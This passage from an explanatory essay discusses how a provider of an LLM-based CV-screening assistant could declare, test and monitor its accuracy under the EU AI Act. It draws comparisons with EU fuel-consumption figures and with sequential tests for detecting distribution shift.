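The rare-failure arithmetic can also put a limit on u. If the company draws 300 recent requests at random and all of them fit a listed scenario, u is below about 1% at 95% confidence, and the limit on overall failures falls to about 2%. Confidence in the combined result is lower, at least 90%, because either part could be wrong. The sample also represents only current users. A scenario-based claim avoids assumptions about the distribution of requests as long as it treats scenarios separately, but an overall rate requires them.

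### Can a model tell that it has left its domain?

A reliable fallback would reduce the problem. If one request in ten is outside the domain and the assistant declines 95% of those, only 0.5% of all requests are both outside the domain and answered, and the limit falls from 10.9% to 1.4%. But the assistant will also decline some requests that belong in the domain. Out of 1,000 requests, it would correctly decline 95. If it also declined 90 of the 900 that belong in the domain, or 10%, nearly half of its refusals would be unnecessary.

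Ordinary software can check a CV's language, its file type, and whether a request came from a button, so these boundaries don't depend on the model's judgment. This is a good reason to define the domain by such features where possible. A boundary like "applicants with steady careers" is much harder to check, because somebody has to decide whether a nurse who becomes a hospital manager has changed careers.

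Detecting that inputs are different is also easier than detecting whether the difference affects performance. Zech and colleagues' network recognised X-rays from another hospital, but that does not indicate how many patients a diagnostic program would misjudge there. A detector that checks only CVs would also miss concept shift, such as when a job stops requiring a licence.

Asking a model whether it can handle a request has not been reliable. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, newer models were no better than older ones at predicting which general-assistant tasks they would fail. The request may also lack the decisive fact, as when a patient reported vomiting but did not mention having diabetes.

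### When developers know the test

NIST printed all 16 of its fixed prompts in the pilot's report. A developer could tune a meal planner until it handles its eight prompts perfectly, which is the same problem as contaminated test questions. Red teaming and field testing are harder to prepare for because people write their own messages. A tester who uses fixed prompts can get some of the same protection by publishing the scenario description, keeping the individual cases secret, and writing new ones for every test.

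Training for a known scenario is legitimate. Waymo should train its cars on construction closures, for example, but the cars may improve only on the closures used in training, not on closures in general. To find out, a developer can hold back whole kinds of case, such as by correcting the system on lanes closed by cones and then testing it on lanes closed by parked trucks.

The software company could do the same with scanned CVs, tuning the assistant on files from some makes of scanner and testing it on files from others. If the assistant gets 94% right on the makes it was tuned on and 85% on the others, an employer with a different make should expect accuracy closer to 85%.

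## What would an adequate declaration contain, and how is it kept true?

An employer cannot find out that its make of scanner matters unless the instructions for use mention scanners. "92% accurate" omits this and nearly everything else needed to interpret the figure. The table shows what the software company could declare instead, using invented numbers, dates and versions.

| Item | Declaration (all details invented) |
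|---|---|
| Task | Recommends "invite" or "do not invite" for office and support jobs |
| Metric | Share of verdicts that match the majority of three recruiters, who judged each CV without seeing the assistant's verdict |
| Applications tested | 1,000 in English, from six private employers, January to June 2026; 150 suitable applicants, 100 career changers |
| Version | Base model of 3 August 2026, company instructions no. 14, temperature 0; tested on 10 August 2026 |
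| Overall accuracy | 92% (95% interval 90.3% to 93.7%) |
| Mistakes | Misses 60 of 150 suitable applicants; recommends 20 of 850 unsuitable ones |
| By group | Steady careers 95% (93.6% to 96.4%); career changers 65% (56% to 74%) |
| Repeated runs | Same verdict in all five runs for 970 of the 1,000 CVs |
| Human role | A recruiter reads every application and decides. In a trial, recruiters were right about 87% of CVs with the assistant and 84% without it |
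| Conditions that lower accuracy | Scanned CVs: 85% on 200 scans. CVs rewritten by a language model: not measured |
| Excluded uses | Rejection without a recruiter; CVs in other languages; summaries, comparisons and letters |
| Retest when | The base model, instructions or settings change; a job's requirements change; monitoring raises an alarm; 12 months have passed |

The company would already have most of this in its records, but the trial with recruiters and the separate test on scans would cost extra. The trial may be worth the money, because it provides the table's only comparison of results with and without the assistant (87% against 84%). The "not measured" entry is also useful, because an employer who sees it knows to check rewritten CVs itself.

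### Where the list comes from

Three recent proposals cover much of this ground. The closest to the example is a checklist for recruitment systems built on someone else's language model, which researchers in Pisa wrote with compliance and software staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act into 94 items and 488 questions. Several of the questions go further than the legal text, including whether the instructions explain what an employer should do when accuracy drops, how much work that would take, and whether the provider has checked with an employer that the advice is workable. Another is what happens to a CV from a group on which nobody has tested the system.

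A provider can answer a question badly, for example by simply saying yes when asked whether its chosen test data are representative. The Industrial AI Robustness Card, the form for factory-sensor models from Windmann and colleagues, makes this harder because it prescribes how to measure. For example, when data arrive in time order, the developer must test on a later period than the one used for training, since a random split would let the model train on data recorded after some of the test data. Ideally, the developer also sets pass marks in advance. Software fills in the card and can export it in machine-readable form, so a new version of the model can have a new card with little extra work. But the card barely covers how people use the model, so it would not have produced the line about recruiters.

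The Validity Case of Mukundan and colleagues starts from the claim someone wants to make and sets out what evidence would support it. In their hiring example, a model accurately predicts which employees will stay for a year. Managers take a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low scorers automatically. The accuracy figure supports the forecast, but only for people like those the employer used to hire. It doesn't support the judgment about diligence or show that automatic rejection would improve recruitment. An assessor would require the employer to drop the claim about diligence, including from the reasons it gives applicants, and to hold back automatic rejection until there was evidence for it.

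Applied to the CV assistant, this would rule out a slogan such as "finds your best future staff". The 92% measures agreement with recruiters, and nobody has followed the applicants into their jobs. Punzi and colleagues would probably bring the same problem to light, because they ask whether the correct answers in the test are subjective, but they don't specify what should follow. Mukundan and colleagues do:

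- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
- If the evidence is too thin, the institution must find more, narrow the use or wait.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, only that use may go ahead, with monitoring.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions.

They also split the work between the provider, which supplies evidence of what the system can do, and the employer, which has to justify using it on its own applicants. This is the most demanding of the three proposals and the least tried. Mukundan and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether different assessors would reach consistent conclusions.

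### The case for one short number

A buyer comparing five products will not want to weigh five tables of twelve rows. If a provider answered each of the 488 questions in 50 words, the document would exceed 24,000 words, and few recruiters would finish it. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the recruiter can understand the accuracy documentation, but they leave user studies of their own toolkit to future work. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a limitation recorded only in technical documents may have little effect on how people use an output. They want such limits built into screens and staff procedures. The assistant could show the 65% next to its verdict on any career changer's CV.

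Regulators also need a number, because nobody can refute "performance may vary". The longer declaration makes that number easier to check. Suppose a company declares only that the assistant is "92% accurate", and an inspector tries it on 1,000 other applications and finds that it gets 85% right. The company can reply that the inspector's applications were harder. If it had also declared the type of job, the period and the results by group, the inspector could collect matching applications, and the company could no longer use that excuse.

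A short label on top of the full table would serve both purposes: "Agrees with recruiters on 92% of CVs, and on 65% for career changers. A recruiter must decide." To stop providers from choosing a flattering second number, a standard could require that number to be the result for the worst group with at least 100 test cases. The label would allow a fair comparison between products only if their providers used the same test.

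### What happened to fuel consumption figures

Every new car in the EU has official fuel consumption and CO₂ values from the same standard laboratory test. Buyers can compare these values, and regulators use the CO₂ values to check whether manufacturers meet their emission targets. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a device that records their fuel use and distance travelled. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) used these records to compare the official values with road use for cars first registered in 2021.

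| Type of car | Official CO₂ (g/km) | On the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 145.3 | 179.8 | 23.7% |
| Diesel | 153.2 | 181.0 | 18.1% |
| Plug-in hybrid | 39.6 | 139.4 | 252% |

Official fuel values can rank petrol cars in the wrong order because the gap between official and real-world consumption varies by manufacturer, with averages ranging from 10% to 32%. A car rated at 6.0 litres per 100 kilometres with a gap of 32% uses about 7.9 litres on the road, while one rated at 6.5 litres with a gap of 10% uses about 7.2. If every petrol car used 23.7% more fuel than its official value, buyers could still rank them correctly.

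Plug-in hybrids show a more serious failure. Their official CO₂ emissions were 73% lower than those of petrol and diesel cars, but their emissions on the road were only 23% lower. The official figure depends on the share of distance assumed to be driven on electric power, and drivers charged their cars much less than the test assumed. A CV assistant's figure has the same weakness if it assumes that recruiters send complete CVs and overrule only wrong verdicts.

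The gap can also grow while the official figure improves. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2024), a research organisation, compared cars from 2009, when the EU adopted its CO₂ standards, with cars from 2022. Official CO₂ values had fallen by 19.5%, but road values, which drivers reported on a website, had fallen by only 5.8%. Part of the difference is probably because manufacturers had to meet a legal target in the laboratory but not on the road.

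The EU kept the single figure but replaced the old test, whose gap had reached about 40% by 2017, with a new one that roughly halved the gap. It is also changing the assumption about electric driving in two steps, from 2025 and 2027. The on-board records made the remaining problem measurable. The Commission's first dataset was weak because it covered only 7.2% of the year's new cars, and 43% of those came from Ford's German company and Mercedes-Benz. The latest one covers 9.9 million vehicles, according to the European Environment Agency. The main result for plug-in hybrids has held up. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026) analysed about 8 million cars and found an average plug-in hybrid gap of 99 grams per kilometre for 2021 to 2023, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026). That is almost the same as the gap in the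 Commission's small sample.

This is a fair argument for a short standard figure, provided everyone uses the same test and someone keeps measuring the gap. CV assistants have no common test, and their logs don't record whether a rejected applicant was suitable.

### Finding out after release

A declaration can become false even if nobody edits it. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an advisory chatbot whose operators rebuilt its library of reference documents every week. Over six weeks, the chatbot's rate of invented statements on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The model had not changed, and the operators never updated the fact sheet that described the system.

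Under the AI Act, both the provider and the employer must watch for this. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its system after release according to a plan. Article 26 requires the employer to monitor how the system operates and, if it finds a risk, to suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. Both need to know how often the assistant is wrong, but the easiest sources are misleading. Complaints come only from people unhappy with the outcome. Recruiters make their final decisions after seeing the assistant's verdict, so a recruiter who accepted every verdict would make the assistant look perfect. A sounder method is to draw applications at random, say 25 a week, and have recruiters judge them without seeing the verdict.

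The employer then has to decide when bad results are more than bad luck. Suppose it runs a standard test on each month's cases, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with a test that stays valid however often anyone looks. For the CV assistant, it could work like this:

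1. The company calculates an upper limit for the error rate in its own test. With 80 errors in 1,000 cases, this is about 10%.
2. It adds a tolerance, such as 3 points, which makes 13%.
3. As new judgments arrive, it recalculates a lower limit for the average error rate since release. This limit has to hold at every moment at once, so it is more cautious than an ordinary one.
4. It raises an alarm when the lower limit passes 13%.

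If each of the two limits has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method requires independent cases and a bounded measure of error, but it doesn't require any assumption about how the applications might change. The judgments can arrive late and in batches. A harmless shift, such as new layouts that the assistant reads equally well, should not set off the alarm.

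*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected delay before the alarm that shrinks as the increase in error grows. At the hospital group, where the assistant is wrong for 20% of applicants, even the most efficient test against a 13% limit would need about 190 judged cases on average, which would take nearly eight weeks at 25 cases a week. If the error rate were 15%, the test would need about 2,200 cases, or 20 months.

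Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit, which suits a declared figure. The company has promised an error rate of 8%, so the limit could be 11%, 3 points higher, regardless of the uncertainty in its original test. The hospital would then need only about 90 cases. This shifts the risk of a lucky test from the employer to the company, which is reasonable because the company chose how many CVs to test.

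A long good record can hide a recent decline, because the test tracks the average since release. If the error rate jumped to 20% after 1,000 cases at 8%, the average would take about another 700 cases to reach 13%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. An employer that does this has to accept occasional false alarms and can control only their average frequency.

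The absence of an alarm does not confirm that the declared figure still holds. The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that every decline is detected, so an employer that judges five CVs a year will probably never get an alarm. An employer that wants to know how the model performs on career changers also needs a separate test for them, and those results will build up more slowly.

### Making a few judgments go further

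*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for human judgments by combining them with a model's. Suppose a language model judges 1,000 applications and finds the assistant wrong about 12% of them. Recruiters judge another 100 and find the assistant wrong about 17%, while the language model finds it wrong about 11% of the same 100. The language model has therefore underestimated the error rate by 6 percentage points, and adding these to the 12% gives an estimate of 18%.

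The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the language model is a poor judge, as long as both sets are random samples of the same applications. A good judge makes the estimate more precise, so a real decline shows up sooner. The method can give a poor judge less weight to limit the noise it adds. Every round still needs some human judgments. Zhang and colleagues tried this on images, language models and a telecommunications task, and report earlier and more accurate detection than with human labels alone.

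### How far may accuracy fall?

The 3-point tolerance was arbitrary, and somebody has to choose it. Paul and Nandy propose a rule for robustness tests that would work equally well for accuracy:

minimum score = the higher of (floor) and (claimed score − tolerance)

The provider takes the claimed score from its own technical documentation, declares the tolerance and records the reasons for both. The floor comes from the state of the art in the field, such as a published benchmark or, eventually, a harmonised standard. With a claim of 92%, a tolerance of 3 points and a floor of 85%, the assistant has to score at least 89%. If the provider claims 86% instead, the assistant has to score at least 85%, because the floor is higher than the 83% the tolerance would allow.

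Tying the minimum to the claim discourages exaggeration, since a provider that advertises 97% has to keep scoring at least 94%. The floor limits how far a provider can lower its claim to pass easily. But a provider could still choose a tolerance so wide that only the floor matters, and for CV screening nobody has published an agreed floor. Paul and Nandy accept that these numbers currently rest on expert judgment, and they aim to put them where an assessor can dispute them.

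The rule also treats the measured score as exact when comparing it with the minimum. With 200 test cases, an assistant whose true accuracy is still 92% would score below the 89% minimum about 5% of the time, and one whose true accuracy had dropped to 86% would pass about 13% of the time. A provider should therefore declare the number of test cases together with the tolerance.

### When the underlying model changes

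A new version of the rented model can do harm without changing the headline figure. Suppose that on the company's 1,000 test CVs it corrects 30 old mistakes, all for people with steady careers, and makes 30 new ones, half of them for career changers. Overall accuracy is still 92%, but accuracy for career changers has fallen from 65% to 50%. The company would notice only if it remeasured every figure in the table and compared the two versions CV by CV.

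The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but it is unclear when a change like this counts as one. Punzi and colleagues say that a new version of the underlying model, for example, may count. Paul and Nandy point out that editing a system's instructions or rebuilding its document library alters its behaviour but does not clearly count. They propose using software to detect such changes and start a retest within four hours, with a human review or a full reassessment for the more serious ones. In two companies' systems, their checks found the same problems as a manual audit, and for the chatbot they took 18 hours of work instead of 72. These results are encouraging but cover only two systems.

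The software company should do the retesting, because it answers for the declared figure and holds the test CVs. The developer has no CVs with verdicts and may not know that its model screens applicants, and an employer may not know that the model has changed. The developer should announce updates in advance and keep the old version running long enough for a comparison. If the results change, the software company should warn employers, and employers whose applicants are unusual should judge a new sample of their own applicants' CVs.

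The company needs a contract to secure that notice. Article 25 of the Act calls for written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and encourages the AI Office to recommend model contract terms. Punzi and colleagues note that the AI Office had not yet published any. A small software company has little power to negotiate with a large developer, so it may have to detect updates itself. It could run the same 100 CVs through the assistant every night. If about three verdicts usually change overnight and one morning 15 have changed, the company should suspect a new model and repeat the full test before it keeps declaring 92%.
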